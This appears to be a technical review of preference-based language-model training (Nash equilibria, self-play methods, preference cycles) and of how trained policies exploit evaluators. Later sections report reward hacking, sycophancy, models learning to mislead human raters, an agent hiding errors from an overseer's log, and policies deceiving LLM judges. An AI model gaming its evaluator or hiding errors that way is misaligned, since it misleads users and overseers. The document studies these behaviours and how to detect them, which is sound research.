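Each output has an average margin of zero against this mixture. Every mixture of the three therefore does too, so no policy beats it. In any three-way cycle, an output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margin is 0.4 between B and C, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.2 between A and B. Dividing each by their sum, 1.2, gives the probabilities of A, B and C in the table.

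Training on scores from a scalar evaluator fitted to the same preferences gives a different result. With evenly sampled pairs, A wins 40% of its comparisons and B and C each win 55%, so the evaluator gives B and C equal scores and A a lower one. Without a KL penalty, training on those scores removes A and leaves the split between B and C to chance. If the split is even, a policy that always writes B beats the trained policy 60% of the time.

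A stronger preference for an output can also make the policy produce it less often at equilibrium. If C beat A every time, a margin of 1 instead of 0.6, the probabilities would become 25% for A, 62.5% for B and 12.5% for C. C would become less likely because the probability of B, which beats C, has to rise to keep C from winning against the policy on average.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

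Christiano argues for the equilibrium by claiming that no alternative reliably outperforms an output $x$ that the equilibrium policy writes with nonzero probability. For every alternative $y$, there is some plausible output $z$ against which $x$ does better than $y$.

The proof starts from the fact that no output beats the equilibrium, so $C(y, \pi^*) \le 0$ for every $y$. The equilibrium's average result against itself is zero, and this is also the average of $C(x, \pi^*)$ over the outputs in its support. None of those numbers is above zero, so all of them must equal zero. For any $x$ in the support and any alternative $y$,

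$$\sum_z \pi^*(z)\,\big[C(x, z) - C(y, z)\big] = 0 - C(y, \pi^*) \;\ge\; 0.$$

An average cannot be zero or more if every term is negative. At least one $z$ in the support must therefore satisfy $C(x, z) \ge C(y, z)$.

Christiano stated the claim with a strict inequality, but if outputs can tie, only the weak inequality is guaranteed. Suppose $x$ ties with both $y$ and $w$, while $y$ beats $w$. Always writing $x$ is an equilibrium, since nothing beats it. But $y$ does as well as $x$ against $x$ and $y$, and better against $w$. If $x$ and $y$ get different results against at least one output in the support, the inequality is strict for some $z$. This is because the differences, $x$'s results minus $y$'s, are not all zero and their average is not negative, so at least one is positive.

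The guarantee rules out any output that does worse than some alternative, whatever the two are compared with. For example, if the choices also include a summary D, a clumsier version of A that does 0.1 worse than A in every comparison, D averages −0.1 against the equilibrium, so the policy never writes it.

The guarantee allows the policy to produce an output that loses badly to another output. Readers prefer C to A 80% of the time, but the policy still sometimes produces A because A does better against B than C does.

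### Whether the equilibrium is good enough

Christiano thinks the minimax equilibrium is the only answer that could be sensible when the developer has nothing but comparisons. He would accept it for most of the uses he had in mind, even if the evaluator reports only wins and losses.

One objection is that the answers are random. Whichever of the three summaries the policy writes, most readers would prefer another: 80% prefer C to A, 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The policy wins half of all comparisons only on average over many draws. But most readers would also prefer another summary to any fixed choice, and the same readers would lose every time. Swamy and colleagues defend randomising because it avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. They also cite a result from voting theory that if two populations each have the same minimax winner, merging them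 does not change it. No rule that always picks a single winner has this property along with the others they want. The property is useful to a developer who combines preference datasets.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable than reward maximisation when the mix of people changes slightly. In their example, three types of people produce a cycle in which each output beats the next about two thirds of the time. When the types are almost equally common, the equilibrium gives each output a probability of about one third. If one type's share is one percentage point below a third and the others make up the difference, the probabilities become 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. A model trained to maximise the reward from a Bradley-Terry evaluator always writes the first output in this case, but always writes the second if the same type is slightly more common than the others.

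This stability depends on the cycle. With only two outputs, a policy at the equilibrium always writes the one that 50.1% of readers prefer, and switches completely if the share falls to 49.9%. Swamy and colleagues show that when a population is split evenly between two options, a small error in a reward model can leave half the people unsatisfied. A small error in the estimated win rate has the same effect on the equilibrium. A KL penalty makes the change gradual in both methods.

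The model randomizes between outputs only when no output beats all the others. If a bare majority of readers favours the same summary, the model always produces it, as it did for the readers who wanted brevity in the earlier two-output example. A developer who wants each group to get its favourite in proportion to its size needs a different rule.

The equilibrium depends on how often each output wins but not on how strongly people prefer it. If the evaluator in the three-summary cycle reported only the majority's choice, every margin would be 1 and each summary's probability would change to one third. Ignoring strength of preference is a larger problem, and Gölz and colleagues' worst-case guarantee for Nash learning limits the resulting loss but doesn't eliminate it. Christiano's view is reasonable when every output with positive probability is acceptable, as with three good summaries in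 different styles, but much less so when one of them could do serious damage.

### Why self-play can circle

Suppose the policy mostly writes A. Then C wins most of its comparisons and becomes more common, which gives B an advantage, and a policy that mostly writes B favours A again. Whether this movement dies out depends on the update rule. A standard one is the multiplicative weights update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,C(y,\,\pi_t)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\,e^{\eta\,C(y',\,\pi_t)}.$$

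Here $\eta$ is the step size and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that beat the current policy gain probability and the others lose it. After one step, the distance from the equilibrium, measured by the KL divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) - \eta\,C(\pi^*, \pi_t) + \log Z_t.$$

The middle term pulls the policy towards the equilibrium whenever the equilibrium beats the current policy, for example when one output beats all the others. In the three-summary cycle, every policy ties with the equilibrium, so the middle term is always zero. The last term is never negative, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which is $e^0 = 1$ here. The policy therefore moves slightly further from the equilibrium at every step, and smaller steps only slow this drift. Starting from equal thirds with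 $\eta = 1$, one step raises the divergence from 0.087 to 0.092.

The average of all the policies does approach the equilibrium. An algorithm's regret after $T$ steps, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, is the amount by which the best single output would have outscored the sequence of policies. Each policy scores zero against itself, so for every output $y$,

$$C(y, \bar\pi_T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(y, \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}, \qquad \bar\pi_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t.$$

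Multiplicative weights with a suitable step size is a no-regret algorithm, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero. To use the average policy, a developer has to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each request, which is expensive with large language models.

### Methods that converge on average

Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO, rewards each output with its average result against the current policy and passes that reward to a no-regret algorithm. The update above is one version of SPO. One model plays both sides, and the average policy is a minimax winner up to an error of $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$, which typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error shrinks roughly as $1/T$, so the ability to handle cycles does little to slow convergence when there are none.

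One test of SPO used a small problem with three options and three groups of people. Each group had consistent preferences, but the pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact equilibrium across a range of group sizes, while training on a continually refitted reward model produced a policy that nearly always chose one option.

A second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The preference function made each position lose to those in the slice of the circle just ahead of it, and favoured positions further from the centre. During training, the robot's final position swept around full circles with a radius of about 10. Its positions were spread evenly on average, as the symmetry of the problem requires, but the policy kept changing. The theorem covers the average of all the checkpoints, whereas the practical version of SPO returns the checkpoint that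 does best on validation data. These experiments did not include language models.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the multiplicative update to language models. They call their method SPPO, and developed it independently of SPO despite the shared name. Taking logarithms of the update gives a target for each output's change in log-probability, and SPPO fits the new policy to it by minimising

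$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

The estimate $\hat P$ is the output's average win probability against a group of samples from the current policy. An output that wins half the time has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. The constant ½ replaces the exact normalising term, which would need more samples to estimate. Wu and colleagues proved that, with the exact term and a perfect fit in every round, the average policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

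They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model, for three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each. PairRM, a pairwise evaluator with 0.4 billion parameters, compared five responses to each prompt, and they trained on the best and worst. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The starting model's win rate was 17.1%.

| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
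|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Repeated DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Repeated identity preference optimisation | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

SPPO was the only one of the three that improved in every round, though another group's DPO model, trained from the same starting point with the same evaluator, reached 26.4%. The theorem explains little of this success. It requires a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the experiment used 1,000. With that step size, the training target multiplies the probability of a response that wins 60% of its comparisons by $e^{100}$, and one pass over the prompts is unlikely to come close to that. Wu and colleagues also evaluated the last policy rather than the average.

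Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, aim at the same update but fit the difference between two outputs, so that the normalising term cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{\pi_t(y')} = \eta\,\big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big].$$

The method collects a large batch of outputs in each round and fits the policy with a classification loss. The theoretical version converges to the equilibrium on average. In the practical version, GPT-4 judges the outputs, some comparisons include GPT-4's own answers, and training uses only pairs in which one output is rated much higher than the other. Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%.

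This result is weak evidence for the game-theoretic part of the method. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical version uses the DPO loss instead of the loss derived in the theory, which makes it essentially repeated DPO. The model also learned from a much stronger teacher, and a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval as well.

### Methods whose last policy settles

A developer who wants to deploy a single model needs the last policy to converge. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD achieves this by adding a KL penalty to both players' payoffs and by moving the opponent towards the reference policy. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the opponent is

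$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\,1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,\eta\beta},$$

and the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,P(y \,\succ\, \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game, they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1 - \eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

Plain self-play drifts outward, and in a cycle nothing counters that drift. Here, the factor $1 - \eta\beta$ shrinks the distance at every step. With a decreasing step size, the divergence after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. For $\beta = 0.1$, this bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 steps.

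The drawback is that the penalty changes the game's equilibrium. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium probabilities for the three-summary cycle are 24%, 48% and 28% instead of 33%, 50% and 17%. A policy that always writes B would beat this mixture 53% of the time. A developer who trusts the evaluator only near the reference model may consider this a minor loss.

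Munos and colleagues trained text summarisation models against the current policy (self-play), the frozen starting model, and mixtures of the two. PaLM 2 preferred the model trained against a mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model over the self-play model 59% of the time, and over the model trained against the frozen starting model 84% of the time. The researchers did little tuning, so the comparison illustrates the method more than it shows which opponent is best.

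Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, try to reach the equilibrium of the original game with a single final model. Their update keeps the policy near both its previous version and a second policy, the magnet:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[P(\pi \succ \pi_k) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{mag}}) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)\Big].$$

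With a fixed magnet and a small enough step size, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1 + \eta\beta$ at every step. If $\eta\beta = 0.01$, the distance halves about every 70 steps. The developer then moves the magnet to the equilibrium just found and starts again. Wang and colleagues prove that each new penalised equilibrium is closer to the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty, and that the sequence converges to it.

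Their implementation takes a shortcut that may lose this guarantee. It uses the same checkpoint $\pi_c$ as both magnet and opponent, and replaces it only at the end of each round. Training each round to its optimum would then give

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_c(y)\,e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi_c)/\beta},$$

which is the multiplicative weights update again, with a large step size if $\beta$ is small. In a cycle, that update moves away from the equilibrium.

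The experiments still favour replacing the opponent regularly. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to give safer answers. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model on 52% of test questions after one round, 70% after two and 80% after three. When trained on the same number of prompts without self-play, the model won only 30% and tied 54%. They conclude that a model trained on comparisons can overfit to its opponent. In a broader test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average score on six standard benchmarks rose only from 33.2 to 34.0 after four rounds.

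A newer method returns to SPPO and adds a penalty to its loss. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use

$$L_{\mathrm{RSPO}} = L_{\mathrm{SPPO}} + \lambda\,R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R$ can be one of several measures of distance from the reference model. Under conditions on $R$ and the step size, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from SPPO's 28.5% to 35.4% with Mistral-7B, and from 38.8% to 43.7% with Llama 3. With Gemma-2B it rose only from 50.5% to 51.8%.

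Tang and colleagues added the penalty mainly because policies trained without one can over-optimise an inaccurate evaluator. Less over-optimisation could explain the gains even if PairRM's preferences contained no cycles, so the results are clearer evidence that regularisation helps than that it stops training from circling.

| Method | Policy that converges | Equilibrium it approaches |
|---|---|---|
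| SPO | Average over training | Original game |
| SPPO | Average over training | Original game |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Average over training | Original game |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Game with a KL penalty |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Last policy | Original game, through a series of penalised games |
| RSPO | Last policy | Game with the chosen penalty |

### How often cycles occur

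These methods differ from simpler self-play mainly when no output beats all the others, so their value depends on how often that happens. Even a single reader who uses two criteria can produce a cycle. A reader who picks the more accurate of two summaries, but picks the shorter one when their accuracy differs by less than five points, can prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.

| Summary | Length | Accuracy |
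|---|---|---|
| A | 60 words | 90 |
| B | 80 words | 93 |
| C | 100 words | 96 |

The reader prefers A to B and B to C because of their length, but prefers C to A because the six-point gap in accuracy is large enough to notice. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such inconsistencies in choices between simple gambles and found them in some people. Swamy et al. and Wu et al. both cite his experiments as a reason to expect cycles, while Munos et al. say researchers have long studied whether people have such preferences. The gambling experiments show that cycles are possible, but they don't measure how common cycles are in preferences between summaries.

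Pooling comparisons from different readers can also create cycles, even when each reader is consistent. If many readers each ranked the outputs at random, the chance that no output would beat every other one in a majority vote would be about 9% with three outputs and 49% with ten. Real readers share many preferences, such as a dislike of factual errors, which should make cycles rarer. Outputs that differ only in style may be closer to the random case.

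When a pairwise evaluator predicts preferences more accurately than a Bradley-Terry one, that is poor evidence of cycles. Wu and colleagues note that Munos and colleagues found such a difference. But in the earlier example of readers who wanted brevity or detail, no set of scores could reproduce the win rates, even though there was no majority cycle.

Munos and colleagues' summarisation results give a rough idea of how often a model judge's preferences form cycles. PaLM 2 compared 14 models with one another, and only two of the 364 possible groups of three form a cycle. Deciding every pair by a coin toss would produce about 91. In one cycle, the ordinary RLHF model beats the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beats a model averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and that model beats the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Both cycles could be noise, because no win rate in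 either is above 51.2% and it takes about 10,000 independent comparisons to distinguish 51% from an even split. One model beat all 13 others, so the equilibrium among these 14 would be to use that model every time.

This count covers one judge and a set of closely related models. The win rates are also averages over many articles, so cycles among summaries of the same article could cancel out.

To measure cycles directly, a developer would compare several outputs for the same prompt, but single verdicts exaggerate the frequency. If three outputs have a true order and the judge reverses each pair independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of an apparent cycle is

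$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

A judge that is wrong 20% of the time would report cycles in 16% of triples that contain none. Repeating each comparison in both orders separates real cycles from these errors, though it takes about 100 verdicts to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split. A cycle among poor outputs leaves the equilibrium unchanged, so the developer should also check whether any cycle involves the best ones.

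## Outputs that win comparisons by exploiting the evaluator

A policy that no other policy beats can still produce bad outputs if the verdicts are flawed. If readers mistake an assertive tone for accuracy, for example, assertive summaries win comparisons because of their tone, and training makes that tone more common. Random errors in the verdicts mostly slow training down, but consistent errors like this one change what the model learns to produce.

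### How a consistent error spreads

Suppose an evaluator picks an assertive summary over an equally good cautious one 70% of the time, which is a margin of 0.4 on the scale of $C$. If a share $p$ of the policy's summaries are assertive, the average results against the policy's own outputs are

$$W(\text{assertive}) = 0.4\,(1-p), \qquad W(\text{cautious}) = -0.4\,p.$$

Assertive summaries average 0.4 more than cautious ones, whatever the share $p$ of summaries that are assertive. When $p$ is 90%, assertive summaries average 0.04 and cautious ones average −0.36. The pressure toward assertiveness ends only when the policy stops writing cautious summaries, which leaves no difference in style to compare. Both styles appear in 57% of groups of eight when $p$ is 90%, and in 8% when $p$ is 99%. The evaluator's error remains, so a cautious summary would still lose most of its comparisons if the policy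 wrote one again.

Length has no such end point, because a summary can always be longer. Suppose the evaluator adds one point for every 100 words and uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert scores into win probabilities. The table shows how many percentage points 20 extra words add to a summary's chance of winning.

| Length of the policy's summaries | Win rate against a fixed 100-word summary | Gain from 20 more words, fixed opponent | Gain from 20 more words, policy's own outputs |
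|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 300 words | 88% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 500 words | 98% | 0.3 | 5.0 |

If the evaluator favours longer outputs and the policy competes with its own outputs, both sides of the comparison grow longer, so extra words always bring the same gain. With a fixed opponent, the incentive to add words fades only once the policy wins nearly every comparison, when its summaries are five times as long as at the start. Replacing the opponent with a newer checkpoint restores the incentive. Real evaluators probably stop favouring extra words at some length, which would end the growth in both cases.

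A consistent error can come from the readers or from the evaluator. If readers misjudge the summaries, an evaluator that predicts their choices perfectly is also wrong. Even when readers judge well, the evaluator may learn a shortcut from their choices, such as counting words. More labels from the same readers can correct the shortcut but not the readers' misjudgement.

### Length and polish

Readers often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, because it may contain more information. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed this preference from the data to the trained model. They trained Llama-7B, an open language model from Meta, with PPO on three sets of preferences:

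- WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions.
- Stack contains technical answers, with upvotes as the preferences.
- RLCD contains chat replies with preferences that a program generated.

To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the evaluator's score rose within each band. With $n_b$ for the share of all outputs in band $b$, the gain apart from length is

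$$\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big).$$

For example, suppose that short answers score 1 and long ones score 2, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average score rises from 1.2 to 1.8, but the gain within each length band is zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
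| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the score gain found within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when the reward was length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned evaluator with a formula that rewards answers for being close to a target length. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with the evaluator. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, 112 fewer than those of the evaluator-trained model, so the extra length brought almost no benefit.

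These win rates come from simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may be biased towards long answers. That bias can't fully explain the results, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

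The original preferences slightly favoured longer answers, and the evaluator exaggerated this bias. On WebGPT, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although it picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of pairs. Balancing the WebGPT data by length reduced the correlation to −0.13 and the accuracy to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. The evaluator had apparently learned mostly a preference for length from those judgements. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

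Other surface habits can spread in the same way. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. They also trained a model to write stories, using an evaluator fitted to people's preferences, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm. Neither an evaluator that judges one reply at a time nor a pairwise evaluator can detect that most replies begin this way, because neither compares outputs across prompts.

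The habits also appeared in text that the evaluator did not score. In the story experiment, the share of reasoning traces in which the model named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

### Agreement with the reader

A reader who holds a mistaken view may prefer an answer that agrees with it. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. They looked for its source in existing preference data and found that a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and learned evaluators sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising outputs against an evaluator sometimes made them less truthful.

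Agreeing with the user is often right, however, so a preference for agreement is not always an error. To separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to grade how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, and to classify the user's claim as valid or invalid. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user in three datasets of human comparisons.

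| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers choosing the more helpful reply) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid factual claim. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response's win rate in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim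 that people generally reward flattery. The preference depends on who judges, what they judge and what instructions they are given.

A slight preference for agreeable answers in the comparison data can have a large effect on the trained model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 59% of comparisons corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.36. If an evaluator learns to add 0.36 to the score of any answer that agrees, and training uses a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by $e^{0.36/0.1}$, or about 35. An answer style that the reference model uses 5% of the time would then appear about 65% of the time. This is an upper estimate of the harm, because agreeing was sometimes correct, and a good evaluator would learn to distinguish those cases.

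Model judges can add a preference for agreement that no person expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on judging criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on criteria that emphasised the values showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Since the researchers chose these values for their likely effect, the result shows that such criteria can cause harm but not that they usually do. Values drawn at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

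The best-known case in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Thumbs-up responses rate single outputs, so the case isn't evidence about comparisons in particular, but it shows that a model can win users' approval and improve on evaluations while having a fault that careful readers notice.

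### Claims that readers cannot easily check

A confident tone influences model judges as well as people. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, model judges often switched their preference to a response that had been rewritten to sound more assertive but contained the same facts. The problem is worse when a reader lacks the time or knowledge to check a claim, because a persuasive explanation can then count for more than a correct answer.

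*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests whether an imperfect training reward causes this by replacing the usual reward with a perfect one. The model earned a reward only for correct answers in a question-answering task, and only for programs that passed every test in a programming task. Correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model's explanations did not become more convincing, and readers often marked themselves as unsure.

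The researchers infer that the ordinary learned reward had taught the model to persuade people even when its answers were wrong, while the perfect reward had fewer side effects. The experiment also shows that approval can understate progress. A developer who compared the models by asking people which answers they found better might have missed the gain in correctness.

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't have the information they need. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person sees only the log. The agent can run a command that discards error messages, so the person has to guess whether an empty log means that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid an error.

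A small calculation shows how this guess affects a comparison. Suppose a harmless empty log is worth 0, a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden error is worth −2, because nobody knows to fix it. If the person believes that an empty log hides an error with probability $q$, its expected worth is $-2q$. The person prefers it to a log with a visible error whenever

$$-2q > -1, \qquad \text{that is, } q < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

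A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides errors values that log at −0.4 and picks it. The choice is reasonable given what the person can see, but it rewards the agent for hiding errors. Asking ten people instead of one doesn't help if they all see the same log. As training makes hidden errors more common, the 20% estimate becomes too low. The incentive reverses only if people learn this and raise their estimate above 50%.

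The same thing happens when readers compare two summaries without the article. They can't tell an invented detail from a true one, and the invented detail may make the summary more interesting. Giving readers the article and enough time to use it removes this source of error. A learned evaluator needs the article too.

### Training against a judge and testing with a stronger one

Researchers can rarely measure exactly how far an evaluator's verdicts have drifted from human judgement, because new human labels are expensive. In a March 2026 study at Meta and Yale, Liu and colleagues replaced people with a stronger model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length before it answers. This "gold-standard" judge labelled about 164,000 examples, which the researchers used to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for GRPO, and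 the gold-standard judge scored the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts.

The main experiments used judges that scored outputs from 0 to 9, some directly and others after reasoning. The researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Almost every judge ended up giving the policies trained with it nearly the highest possible score, but the gold-standard judge's scores were very different.

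| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge before policy training | Gold-standard scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with written criteria from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Rose |
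| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Rose |

On this scale, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict which judges would resist reward hacking, because such a set contains ordinary outputs, while training pushes the model toward outputs that the judge gets wrong. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but training on the larger judge's scores led to clear reward hacking. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline that followed.

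Gold-standard scores under the reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, because the policy had found a way to mislead the judge about the quality of its answers. The rise had looked like a success until the researchers read the outputs. The Llama-3.1-8B policy used this method consistently in the more than 100 outputs they checked by hand. The judge's instructions already warned about outputs designed to win a high score, and several further rewrites of the instructions did not help.

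The method also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard, which compares each model's answers with a baseline model's, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's creative writing about 90% of the time. This placed a model with 8 billion parameters above much stronger ones, such as Gemini 2.5. The other two policies did much worse on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

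Liu and colleagues also tested pairwise judges, but with only one size of judge and one policy, because training took about six times as long on the same hardware. Each output's reward was its win rate within its group of eight. The fine-tuned judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard on 90.0% of pairs, and the one with reasoning on 94.8%. As with scores, training with the judge without reasoning produced severe reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge produced outputs that did well with the gold-standard judge by deceiving it.

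| Policy | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the scalar reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3, for comparison | 92.4% | 86.8% |

The policy trained on comparisons was far better at exploiting this benchmark on difficult prompts. The benchmark also compares two answers, so the policy may have learned to take advantage of weaknesses specific to pairwise judging. However, the pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the scalar judge had 4 billion, so judge size could also explain the difference.

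These experiments are strong evidence that comparison does not prevent reward hacking. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens with human judges, because both the gold standard and the benchmark judge were language models. A person reading the Llama policy's outputs would probably have rejected them at once. But people can be misled too, as human readers were by the misleading explanations in the 2024 study.

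### Checking for reward hacking

When the reward is a win rate, developers cannot detect this exploitation from the average reward within a group, because every win for one output is a loss for another and the average is always one half. Liu and colleagues describe this average as zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean. The average can measure position bias, however, if the developer has each pair judged twice, once in each order, and credits each output only for the comparison in which it comes first. An average of 58% would then mean that the judge picks the first output 58% of the time.

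Liu and colleagues compared their pairwise-trained policies with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o, throughout training. This check needs a different judge from the one used in training, because a policy that exploits the training judge will appear to improve against the baseline if the same judge picks the winners.

The typical sign of reward hacking is that the training evaluator's score rises while an independent measure falls. Baldo and colleagues saw this in both of their tasks. On a counselling benchmark, the model peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the training evaluator's score kept rising.

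Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same sign when a program computed the reward. Their policies earned rewards for obeying constraints on the output, such as its format. On average, the five models went from meeting the constraints on 27% of prompts to 45%, but the quality of their answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

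An outside model can have the same weaknesses as the training judge, as GPT-4.1 did in the study by Liu and colleagues, so a sudden jump in all the scores is another reason to read the outputs.

In a blind human review, reviewers should see outputs from the old and new policies in random order, without knowing which is which. A developer needs about 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 800 to detect a preference of 55%. Fewer are enough to find a fault as obvious as the one in the Llama policy's outputs.

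Blind reviewers can still approve wrong answers that they have no way to check, and approval rates alone would not reveal this. A developer can test for it by including some prompts with known answers and recording how often reviewers approve wrong answers to them. If that share rises during training, the model is becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

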